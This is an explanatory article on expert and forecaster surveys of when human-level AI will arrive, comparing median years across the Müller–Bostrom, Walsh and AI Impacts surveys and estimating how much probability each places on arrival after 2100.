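# When experts and forecasters expect human-level AI: median dates and the probability of arrival after 2100

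## What a timeline survey asks and how to read the answers

An AI timeline survey is a poll about when machines will match or surpass people at nearly all work. Since 2012, researchers have surveyed conference audiences, thousands of published AI researchers and trained forecasters. The main result is usually the median year, by which respondents think arrival is as likely as not. In October 2023, for example, 1,714 AI researchers answered the main timing question of a large survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) comb
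ines their answers into one probability curve, which reaches 50% in 2047.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, marked two further points on the same curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110, so slightly more than a fifth of the probability falls after 2100. The curve reaches 50% after 24 years and 80% after another 63. These figures are consistent because a median fixes only one point of a forecast, not how the probability is spread on either side.

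### One respondent's forecast

Suppose a hypothetical respondent, surveyed in 2023, gives human-level AI a 10% probability of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The respondent's arrival distribution is the full set of such probabilities, one for every year. Its graph is a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall, since AI that has arrived by 2045 has also arrived by 2046. The median year is where the curve crosses 50%, here 2045. The late tail is the stretch far to the right, where the last of the probability lies.

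The three answers divide the future into four periods. The respondent gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2032, 40% between 2032 and 2045, 40% between 2045 and 2090, and 10% after 2090. The two middle periods have the same probability, but the first lasts 13 years and the second 45, so an average year in the first gets more than three times the probability of an average year in the second. Most timeline forecasts are similarly stretched toward later dates, because arrival cannot come before the survey date but has no latest possible date.

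About 2100 the respondent has said rather little. If 90% falls before 2090, the probability after 2100 is somewhere between zero and 10%, and its exact value depends on how one continues the curve:

- A straight line through the 2045 and 2090 points reaches almost 99% in 2100 and leaves about 1%.
- The yearly arrival chance is the probability that the AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If it stays at its average for 2045 to 2090, roughly 3.5%, about 7% remains after 2100.
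- If the respondent thinks that AI which has not come by 2090 will never come, the whole 10% remains.

All of these fit the same three answers. If the respondent had named 2150 as the 90% year, the probability of arrival after 2100 could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Moving the median from 2045 to 2035 would leave the original range of zero to 10% unchanged, so a forecaster can bring the median forward by a decade without implying anything new about arrival after 2100.

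A respondent's median is the year at which their own curve crosses 50%. A group's median can be either the middle value of those years or the median of a pooled curve, which combines many people's answers into one distribution. The 2047 figure is the median of a pooled curve. Such a curve can have a long tail because individuals are unsure, because they disagree with one another, or both.

Survey researchers prefer medians to averages because a few very late dates can distort an average. The 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) accepted any year up to 5000. If 99 people answer 2045 and one answers 5000, the average moves by about 30 years and the median stays at 2045.

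### The two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group, runs a series of surveys that ask about human-level AI using two terms. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), its questionnaire for the second round, defines both. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it without human help, better and more cheaply than people can.

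Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." They are therefore met once someone could build the machines, even if no employer uses them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the questionnaire's instruction contradicts that reading. The standard is still demanding because it includes physical work. A system that outperformed every programmer and lawyer but could not perform surgery would satisfy neither definition.

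Respondents date FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two events should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. They do not claim to know why respondents date the two so far apart.

Besides using different nouns, the FAOL and HLMI questions differ in their lead-ins and assumptions. Respondents who get the FAOL question start by estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimate when all work will be. The HLMI question has no such lead-in. It begins by asking respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", which the FAOL question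 does not.

Because of that assumption, a respondent who fears that a war might set research back by a century must leave that risk out of an HLMI answer, but may include it in an FAOL answer. The HLMI probability after 2100 is therefore the probability of late arrival if science continues. Anyone who wants the overall chance that HLMI has not arrived by 2100 should presumably add something for the disruptions that the question excludes.

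### The two question formats

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two formats for questions about arrival dates, and the respondent keeps that format for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The longest horizons differ because of a mistake in an earlier round, which Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

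A person with consistent beliefs about when AI will arrive would describe the same curve in either format. If straight lines connect the invented respondent's three stated points, the fixed-years answers in 2023 would have been about 13% for 2033, 44% for 2043 and 66% for 2063. Real respondents are less consistent, and those given the fixed-years format systematically forecast later arrival.

The formats also differ in how far ahead their answers extend. A respondent can place the 90% year in any century, including after 2100, but the fixed-years answers from 2023 stop at 2063 for HLMI and 2073 for FAOL. The invented respondent's 66% for 2063 leaves 34%, and we can't tell how much of that belongs to the 2070s, to the twenty-second century or to no date at all.

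### Three sources for a probability after 2100

The best way to estimate the probability of arrival after 2100 is to ask respondents how likely arrival is by 2100 and subtract their answer from 100%, so an answer of 70% leaves 30%. The question's wording can still affect the answer, but the estimate comes directly from the respondent, without any assumption about the shape of a curve. AI Impacts' timing questions do not include a question about 2100, since their furthest horizon is 50 years.

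A respondent's 90% year only bounds the probability they give to arrival after 2100. That probability is at most 10% if the year falls before 2100 and at least 10% if it falls after. If a survey's median 90% year is 2080, half the respondents chose 2080 or later, and some may have chosen dates centuries away. The group's average probability of arrival after 2100 can then be well over 10%, even though the typical respondent's is not.

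The remaining source is a fitted curve, and the fifth of the probability in the 2023 result comes from it. The analyst picks a family of curves, finds the member closest to a respondent's three points, and can then read off a probability for any year, including years not covered by the questions. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, which start at zero on the date of the survey and climb towards 100%. It then averages the individual curves into a pooled curve, which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the aggregate forecast.

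A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one bad fit, in which a respondent gave a 90% probability of arrival within 150 years but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The curve reduces the probability of no arrival in that time from one in ten to one in 5,000. Respondents never saw the curves, so they could not object.

Adamczewski also refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled result barely changed. Errors of this kind therefore matter a good deal for individuals but much less for the whole group. For everyone who answered in the fixed-years format, though, the part of any such curve after 2063 or 2073 is still the analyst's extrapolation.

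A curve can be read in either direction, to find the year for a given probability or the probability for a given year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a 2019 survey both ways. In the main 2019 sample, the probability reaches 50% in 2060, 80% in 2088 and 90% in 2107. The probability of arrival after 2100 is therefore between 10% and 20%, and linear interpolation between the last two points gives about 14%.

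### "After 2100" and "never"

Subtracting the probability of arrival by 2100 from 100% gives the probability that human-level AI will arrive after 2100 or never. Someone who is sure it will arrive in about 2150 and someone who thinks machines will never reach that level would both answer 0% for 2100, so the result is 100% for both.

Most questionnaires do not distinguish people who think human-level AI will never arrive from people who expect it very late. In the fixed-years format, someone who firmly believes it will never arrive enters zero three times, and so does someone who expects it in 300 years. The fixed-probabilities format asks for a number of years, and some respondents typed "never" or "infinity". In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues replaced these entries with 100,000,000 years, and they report that the choice of ceiling made no difference to their analysis. In the 2022 data,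 they used the highest figure given by any other respondent. Both methods turn "never" into a very late date, and so does fitting a gamma distribution, because its cumulative probability always approaches 100% eventually.

Some polls have offered "never" as a separate answer from a late date. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never", according to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers. A combined category would have held 81% of respondents and hidden the even split between the two answers. Each participant picked one option, so these shares don't measure how confident anyone was. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes another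 such poll, in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence and included "never" among four possible answers.

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a less demanding standard than AI Impacts uses. Their survey offered a "never" box beside each probability. Of the 170 respondents, 2 ticked it for 10%, 7 for 50% and 28 for 90%.

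A respondent who ticked "never" at 90% sees a more than 10% chance that HLMI never arrives, but doesn't necessarily expect that outcome. The 28 people who did so, 16.5% of the total, include people who think HLMI will probably arrive as well as outright sceptics. Müller and Bostrom left all these ticks out of their averages, so their published 90% year describes only the respondents who named one.

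Medians also differ in how they treat "never". An unconditional median is the year by which the probability of arrival reaches 50% across all possible futures, including those in which the AI never comes. A conditional median assumes that the AI does come, either at some point or before a stated date. If the invented respondent's last 10% were all "never", the conditional median would be the year in which the original curve reaches 45% (half of 90%), a little before 2045. A person who gave arrival only a 40% chance in total would have a conditional median but no unconditional one.

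### The surveys

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013, and Walsh surveyed experts in AI and robotics, as well as non-experts, in 2017. AI Impacts and its collaborators have surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results. The December 2024 results came out only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article from Portfolio, summarises them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, in 2022 and again in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting site, takes forecasts from anyone who registers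 and updates its community figures continuously.

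## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012 and 2013, and Walsh's follow-up

Before 2012, most evidence on expert timelines came from small polls. In one, published by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973, 63 computer scientists estimated how many years away a machine with adult human intelligence was. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts their median answer at 50 years, or 2022, though they seem to have had only five answers to choose from. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. They estimated when a machine would pass a Turing test (roughly, converse like a person), and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median years as 2020 for a 10% probability, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

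### Four groups of respondents

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample, so they invited about 550 people from four groups. Some had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where most participants were theorists and many doubted claims of easy progress. Others had attended two linked meetings on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. The rest were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, or were among the 100 most cited living authors in AI. People in several groups received one invitation, but their reply counted in each group, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

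Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI covers only "most human professions". They later thought that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could replace drivers, clerks and shop assistants might come close to the second standard but fall far short of the first.

Respondents first chose from a list of research approaches that might lead to HLMI, a question intended to make them think about what it would take. Then, assuming that science would continue without major disruption, they gave a year for each of the three probabilities. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

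| Group | Replies (response rate) | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

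The medians are the middle values of the years that respondents named, not points on a pooled curve.

### Why the mean year is four decades later than the median

Across the whole sample, the median year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081 because a few very late answers pulled it upward. Early answers could not offset them because the scale began in 2012, only 28 years before the median.

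The published standard deviation, 153 years, gives a rough idea of how late those answers were. If even one of the 163 people who named a 50% year had chosen 5000, the standard deviation would have been at least 230 years, so no one can have answered that late. If ten people had answered 2700 and everyone else 2040, the mean would be about 2081 and the standard deviation about 158 years, close to the real figures. The real answers were no doubt more scattered, but ten people out of 163 could move the mean by four decades.

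The difference is larger for the 90% year, where the overall median was 2075 and the mean 2183. In all four groups, the median fell before 2100 and the mean after it. The experts therefore appear much more confident of HLMI this century judging by the medians than by the means.

### What happens to the "never" answers

None of these averages includes the "never" answers. The omission hardly matters for the 50% year, where only seven respondents (4.1% of the sample) ticked "never". Placing those seven after the latest date would move the median by only three or four places in the ordered list of answers.

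For the 90% year, 142 respondents gave a date and 28 answered "never". Including the "nevers" moves the midpoint from between the 71st and 72nd answers to between the 85th and 86th. The median for the full sample was therefore probably later than 2075, though the published tables do not show by how much.

The "never" ticks also set a minimum for the group's average probability that HLMI arrives after 2100 or never. A tick for the 90% year implies at least a 10% probability that HLMI never arrives, a tick for the 50% year at least 50%, and a tick for the 10% year at least 90%. If everyone who ticked "never" for a low probability also ticked it for the higher ones, these answers alone make the minimum just under 4%. Respondents who named a 90% year after 2100 raise it further.

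In the opening question, about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this answer means that HLMI is impossible, yet only two people ticked "never" for the 10% year. The share is close to the 16.5% who ticked "never" for the 90% year, so perhaps many of the same people chose both and meant to express strong doubt rather than certainty.

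Bostrom thought that the survey gave too little probability to late arrival. A commenter in *Superintelligence reading group 2*, an online discussion of his 2014 book, quotes him as saying that a 10% probability of HLMI not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, seems too low, and asks whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of many experts. The objection is reasonable, but the 2075 figure doesn't fully represent that combined judgement because it excludes the 28 people who gave the most sceptical answer available.

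An earlier poll is another reason for caution about the 90% year. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150 from 35 participants at another conference. Its 50% year is ten years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but its 90% year is 75 years later. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their respondents as a small, self-selected group, so the comparison mainly indicates how unstable a 90% year can be in samples of this size.

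### Did the choice of experts matter?

Of the 170 replies, 72 came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the most cited authors. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh objects that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. The medians give his objection some support. The median 50% year was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most cited authors, and the median 90% years were 2065 and 2070. But the mean 50% years were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072.

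Only 29 cited authors replied, so a few different answers could have changed these gaps considerably. Still, the AGI group probably affected the headline result, because the overall median matched its median of 2040, while each of the other three groups had a median of 2048 or later.

Sceptics may also have been less willing to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups and pressed them by email. Three replied, and the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group did. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected later arrival, but acknowledged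 that the sample was too small for confidence. The sceptics least willing to take part may well be among the 25 who still did not reply.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that found a larger difference between groups. Complete replies came from 119 attendees of two mainstream AI conferences and 45 attendees of a conference on human-level AI. One question asked when a single, broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The analysis adjusted for respondents' jobs, regions and gender. If the paper used natural logarithms, the human-level-AI group expected to wait a little less than half as long as the others, and the interval between their 10% and 90% years was also less than half as wide. In this survey, the choice of respondents therefore affected the late dates as well as the median.

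None of this shows which group is right. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection accounts for at most about two decades of difference between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of others in AI. It adds that expertise could also explain the gap, since people who work on AGI may know more about how close it is.

Etzioni surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to get a more accurate picture of what leading researchers thought, as he explained in MIT Technology Review (2016). Eighty of the 193 Fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. These answers do not necessarily contradict Müller and Bostrom's. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen "more than 25 years", and superintelligence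 is a higher standard than HLMI. The 25% who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with the 4.1% who gave that answer when Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI was 50% likely, although the higher standard may partly explain this difference too.

### Walsh's three samples

In January and February 2017, Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question to larger groups, using the same definition and the same three probabilities. His 200 AI experts had published at one of two leading AI conferences. The 101 robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference or were Fellows in the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. The 548 non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics, who followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

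Walsh changed the questionnaire in two ways. Respondents first judged whether automation would threaten each of 70 occupations in the next two decades. They then answered the HLMI question by choosing one of eight options (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never") instead of naming any year. Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the two nearest dates.

| Sample | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
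|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (200) | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts (101) | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts (548) | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh thought that recent advances in deep learning might have led experts to give earlier dates than in 2012, but also that experts outside AGI would be more cautious. His AI experts gave later dates. Their 50% year was 2061, about two decades after the 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and close to the 2060 that machine-learning researchers gave in 2019 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors had given 2050, about halfway between 2040 and 2061, so the absence of an AGI group from Walsh's survey may explain roughly half the difference.

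The new format may explain some of the rest, because a list that includes 2075, 2100 and "after 2100" can make late dates seem ordinary. It can't explain all of it, since the non-experts used the same form and their median was 2039. Their answers were closer to those of Müller and Bostrom's respondents than to those of Walsh's experts.

The experts' caution about HLMI matched their other answers. On average, the AI experts considered 31 of the 70 occupations at risk, compared with 36.5 for the non-experts. People who gave later dates for HLMI also typically considered fewer occupations at risk. This makes it less likely that the late dates were careless guesses, but they could still be wrong. Walsh also doesn't report response rates for his experts, so his sample could have a selection problem too.

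### Does the experts' 90% year fall after 2100?

The exact years, 2109 and 2118, mean little because the latest year respondents could choose was 2100. The data show only that fewer than half the experts in each sample chose 2100 or earlier as the year by which human-level AI would have a 90% chance of arriving, and that the rest chose "after 2100" or "never".

To turn this into a year, Walsh had to assign a year to "after 2100", and the paper does not specify which. Suppose that 45% of a group choose 2100 or earlier and another 25% choose "after 2100". The median is then a fifth of the way from 2100 to the year the analyst assigns. If that year is 2150, the median is 2110, and if it is 2300, the median is 2140. The nine-year gap between the AI and robotics experts' medians depends on the same choice.

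The comparison is further complicated by "never" answers, which Müller and Bostrom excluded from their medians. Walsh's graphs include "never" as the last option, following "after 2100", so his medians appear to count those answers. His method would have produced a later 90% year even with the same respondents.

With those reservations, Walsh's typical expert gave at least a 10% probability to arrival after 2100 or never, and Müller and Bostrom's typical respondent gave at most 10%. The true figures could be as close as 11% and 9%. A rough estimate of the difference can be made by assuming that the yearly chance of arrival stays constant after the 50% year, at the level implied by the 50% and 90% years. Müller and Bostrom's overall medians then give about a 3% probability of arrival after 2100, and the medians for Walsh's non-experts give less than 1%. Those for his AI experts give about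 13%, though that figure relies on their 90% year of 2109. The 50% years for Walsh's experts and Müller and Bostrom's respondents differ by two decades, and on this estimate their probabilities of arrival after 2100 differ by about ten percentage points.

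## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers, 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom surveyed different people from Walsh and used a different questionnaire, so it is hard to tell how much of the two-decade gap between the two surveys' median years reflects a change of opinion. AI Impacts avoided part of this problem by asking the same kind of researcher nearly identical questions four times. Over those four surveys, the median year for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042. The probability of arrival after 2100 is much harder to track, because AI Impacts does not ask for it and the published curves may not be comparable.

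### Whom AI Impacts invited

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has published in a fixed list of venues, so it doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. In 2016 the venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey used the same two but contacted only a random subset of their authors, because another team was running its own survey. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR, and it used the same six venues in December 2024.

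| Round | Venues | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the fourth round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

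The number of replies analysed in 2024 is much smaller than the number received because, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts had invited some people by mistake and later removed them. They accounted for 472 of the 2,052 replies, or 23%. If the same share of invitations was mistaken, about 15,300 went to the right people, and their response rate is still about 10%.

In 2023 AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each for about 15 minutes of their time. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by the project's leader, Katja Grace, gives the total as roughly $100,000. She and her colleagues had tried different payment amounts over the years to see which drew more replies. They also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. In 2022, 8% or 9% of recipients replied to the first invitations, and reminders roughly doubled that share.

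The response rate has fallen in every round. The mailing list grew twelvefold between 2016 and 2023, which may explain some of the early decline, since longer lists tend to get lower response rates. List length can't explain the drop from 15% to 10% in 2024, when the list was about as long as the year before.

### The medians in four rounds

All the dates below are medians of pooled curves. The waits run from the year of the survey.

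| Round | HLMI median | Wait | FAOL median | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

Published sources give the 2022 HLMI median as either 2059 or 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first account of that round, gives 2059, a wait of 37 years. Grace and colleagues later described the 2023 median of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 median, which puts the 2022 median at 2060. A prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, also lists 2060, but gives the 2023 median as 2048 rather than AI Impacts' 2047. Rounding probably explains both of these minor differences.

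In its 2022 post, AI Impacts described the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only one or two years closer. Nearly all the revision to the date came in the following two and a half years, when it moved 17 or 18 years closer.

The largest single change in the median, about 13 years, came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval, and those releases are an obvious possible cause. But AI Impacts also went from surveying two venues to six, and AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics than the original two conferences, so some of the change may come from asking different people. The median then moved another five years, to 2042. A change of venues cannot explain that shift because the list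 stayed the same, though a lower response rate could have changed who answered.

The FAOL median has moved less smoothly. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI median barely changed, and then 48 years earlier in about 15 months. Taken at face value, the second shift means that researchers changed their minds about when labor will be automated.

These swings are less dramatic than they look, because the FAOL curve rises so slowly that its late median is unstable even when opinions are fairly steady. In the 2023 survey, the curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, an average gain of about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a five-point change in the group's probability moves the median by ten years. The HLMI curve took 20 years to cover the same 40 points, so the same change moves its median by two or three years.

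The gap between the pooled curve and the typical respondent is also large for FAOL. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answers in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance (2066), 100 years for 50% (2116) and 200 years for 90% (2216). The pooled curve reached 50% in 2138, 22 years later than the median answer.

The gap between the two medians was 77 years in 2016, grew to over a century in 2022, and shrank to 56 years in 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still has no clear explanation for the gap.

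### The 2019 survey and the people who answered twice

Each AI Impacts round draws a new sample, so the median can change because the respondents are different as well as because opinions have changed. Zhang and colleagues could partly separate these two causes because, in late 2019, they surveyed 296 researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML and also recontacted participants from the 2016 round.

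Zhang and colleagues asked their main sample a different question. Their definition required machines to be collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one. AI Impacts requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. An easier standard should bring an earlier date, but the pooled median was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 of three years earlier. If the easier definition had its expected effect, researchers had come to expect human-level AI slightly later than before.

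The people who answered twice also gave later dates the second time. Zhang and colleagues could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, about a seventh of everyone who had replied in 2016. This group's pooled median moved from 2062 to 2076. Its probability of arrival after 2100, interpolated from the paper's tables, rose from about 13% to about 28%.

The 49 people who took the second survey had answered much like the whole sample in 2016. Their median was within a year of the whole sample's, and their probability of arrival after 2100 was within about a percentage point. The group's small size is a bigger weakness than any bias in who agreed to be surveyed again. Each person contributes about two percentage points of the pooled curve, so a 15-point rise requires only the equivalent of seven or eight people moving all their probability from before 2100 to after it. Zhang and colleagues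 found that the change in the median was not statistically significant.

Still, these are the only results in the series that follow the same people over time, and their forecasts moved later between 2016 and 2019, before the appearance of the systems that presumably prompted the revisions of 2023. No comparable result exists for the later period, so it is unclear how many researchers moved their own dates earlier after 2022 and how many of the earlier dates came from new respondents.

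### The probability after 2100, round by round

The figures below are readings from pooled curves.

| Survey | Median of pooled curve | Probability after 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, all respondents | 2061 | about 13% |
| 2019, main sample | 2060 | about 14% |
| 2016, the 49 who answered twice | 2062 | about 13% |
| 2019, the same 49 | 2076 | about 28% |
| 2023, HLMI | 2047 | 20% to 25% |

The first four rows are linear interpolations from Zhang and colleagues' published tables. The 2023 row is based on two points of the curve that Adamczewski describes, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The probability of arrival after 2100 must therefore be more than 20%, and a straight line between the points gives 25%. If the chance of arrival in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant between 2047 and 2110, the figure is 23%. A curve that flattens faster would give slightly less, so the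 best guess is 21% to 23%.

The table seems to show that between 2016 and 2023 researchers moved their median date 14 years earlier but raised their probability of arrival after 2100 by eight to ten points. These changes are compatible, because a group can become more confident of arrival by 2047 and also more doubtful of arrival by 2100 if it hasn't happened by 2047. Someone who expects current methods either to succeed soon or to stall would make such a forecast.

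But it requires a large change in shape. In the 2016 figures, the probability rises from 50% in 2061 to about 87% in 2100, equivalent to a 3.4% yearly chance of arrival after the median year. The equivalent in the 2023 figures is 1.4%. Researchers would have had to cut their yearly chance for the later decades by more than half while becoming more optimistic about the earlier ones.

A difference in method could produce the same pattern with no change of opinion. AI Impacts' pooled curve averages everyone's probabilities, so a respondent who puts 90% on arrival after 2100 contributes all of that to the average. A curve that followed the middle respondent would lose most of that probability. Even two averaged curves can differ at dates well past the median if the analysts fitted individual answers in different ways. Comparisons among the first four rows are fairly safe because Zhang and colleagues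 tabulated their own figures together, but a different team calculated the 2023 figures.

The samples also differ, because the 2016 and 2019 surveys sampled authors at two conferences and the 2023 survey sampled authors from six venues. The broader mix may have included more researchers who doubt that human-level AI will arrive this century. For all these reasons, the table does not establish that the probability of arrival after 2100 grew while the median date moved earlier. It is hard to argue that the probability shrank, though, because differences in method and sample would then have to account for more than the entire apparent rise.

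The FAOL medians give a rougher estimate of the probability of arrival after 2100, using only AI Impacts' own surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median fell after 2100, so that probability was above 50%. The December 2024 median of 2098 is the first to fall in this century, which puts the probability just under 50%.

In the 2023 survey, the probability of FAOL was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. A straight line between those points leaves 58% after 2100, and a curve that rises faster at first leaves less, so the true figure is probably between 50% and 58%. Between 2023 and 2024, the FAOL median moved 18 years earlier and the probability of arrival after 2100 fell by between one and nine points. The change in probability is more informative for someone planning for the whole century.

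The published summaries of the 2022 and 2024 rounds lead with medians, and a median of 2059 or 2042 puts no useful limit on the probability of HLMI arriving after 2100. If every waiting time in the 2023 curve shrank in proportion to the median wait, which fell from 24 years to 18, the 80% point would come in about 2090, and the 2024 probability of arrival after 2100 would be roughly 17% to 20%. If researchers had revised only the near decades and left the rest of the curve alone, that probability would still be 21% to 23%. Both assumptions are arbitrary, but the five-year fall in the median is compatible with almost no change in the probability after 2100.

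The same method fails badly over the longer interval, which is a reason not to rely on it. Stretching the 2023 curve to fit the 45-year wait of 2016 would leave more than a third of the probability after 2100, compared with 13% in Zhang and colleagues' tables. Either the shape of opinion changed a lot in seven years or the curves are not alike. AI Impacts has published the code for its reanalysis of the 2023 data, so producing consistent figures for 2100 should not be difficult.

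### The researchers who did not reply

Roughly five in six of the people invited in 2023 did not answer, and nine in ten did not in 2024. The results are useful only to the extent that non-respondents resemble respondents. Without any assumption about non-respondents, if respondents give an average probability of 22% to arrival after 2100, the average for everyone invited could be anywhere from 3% to 88%, depending on what the 85% who did not answer believe.

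A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. The objection is about risk, but it could also apply to dates, since a researcher who thinks human-level AI is centuries off has little reason to answer a questionnaire about it.

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested about 10% for mailing lists of more than 20,000. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did as well as could be expected, but a 10% response rate can be normal for a long list and still leave a seriously unrepresentative sample.

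Grace also criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for excluding about 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts excluded 23% of the replies in its own 2024 round, but the reason (mistaken invitations) is known and has no obvious connection with respondents' opinions.

The evidence on what people did after opening the 2023 survey is better. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. On average, people answered 96% of the questions they saw. The most skipped question, which 90% answered, asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of the sample, so individual results rest on small numbers of answers, which some critics had mistaken for a sign that many respondents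 skipped questions. Little bias can come from people giving up midway, so most of the remaining doubt concerns those who never opened the survey.

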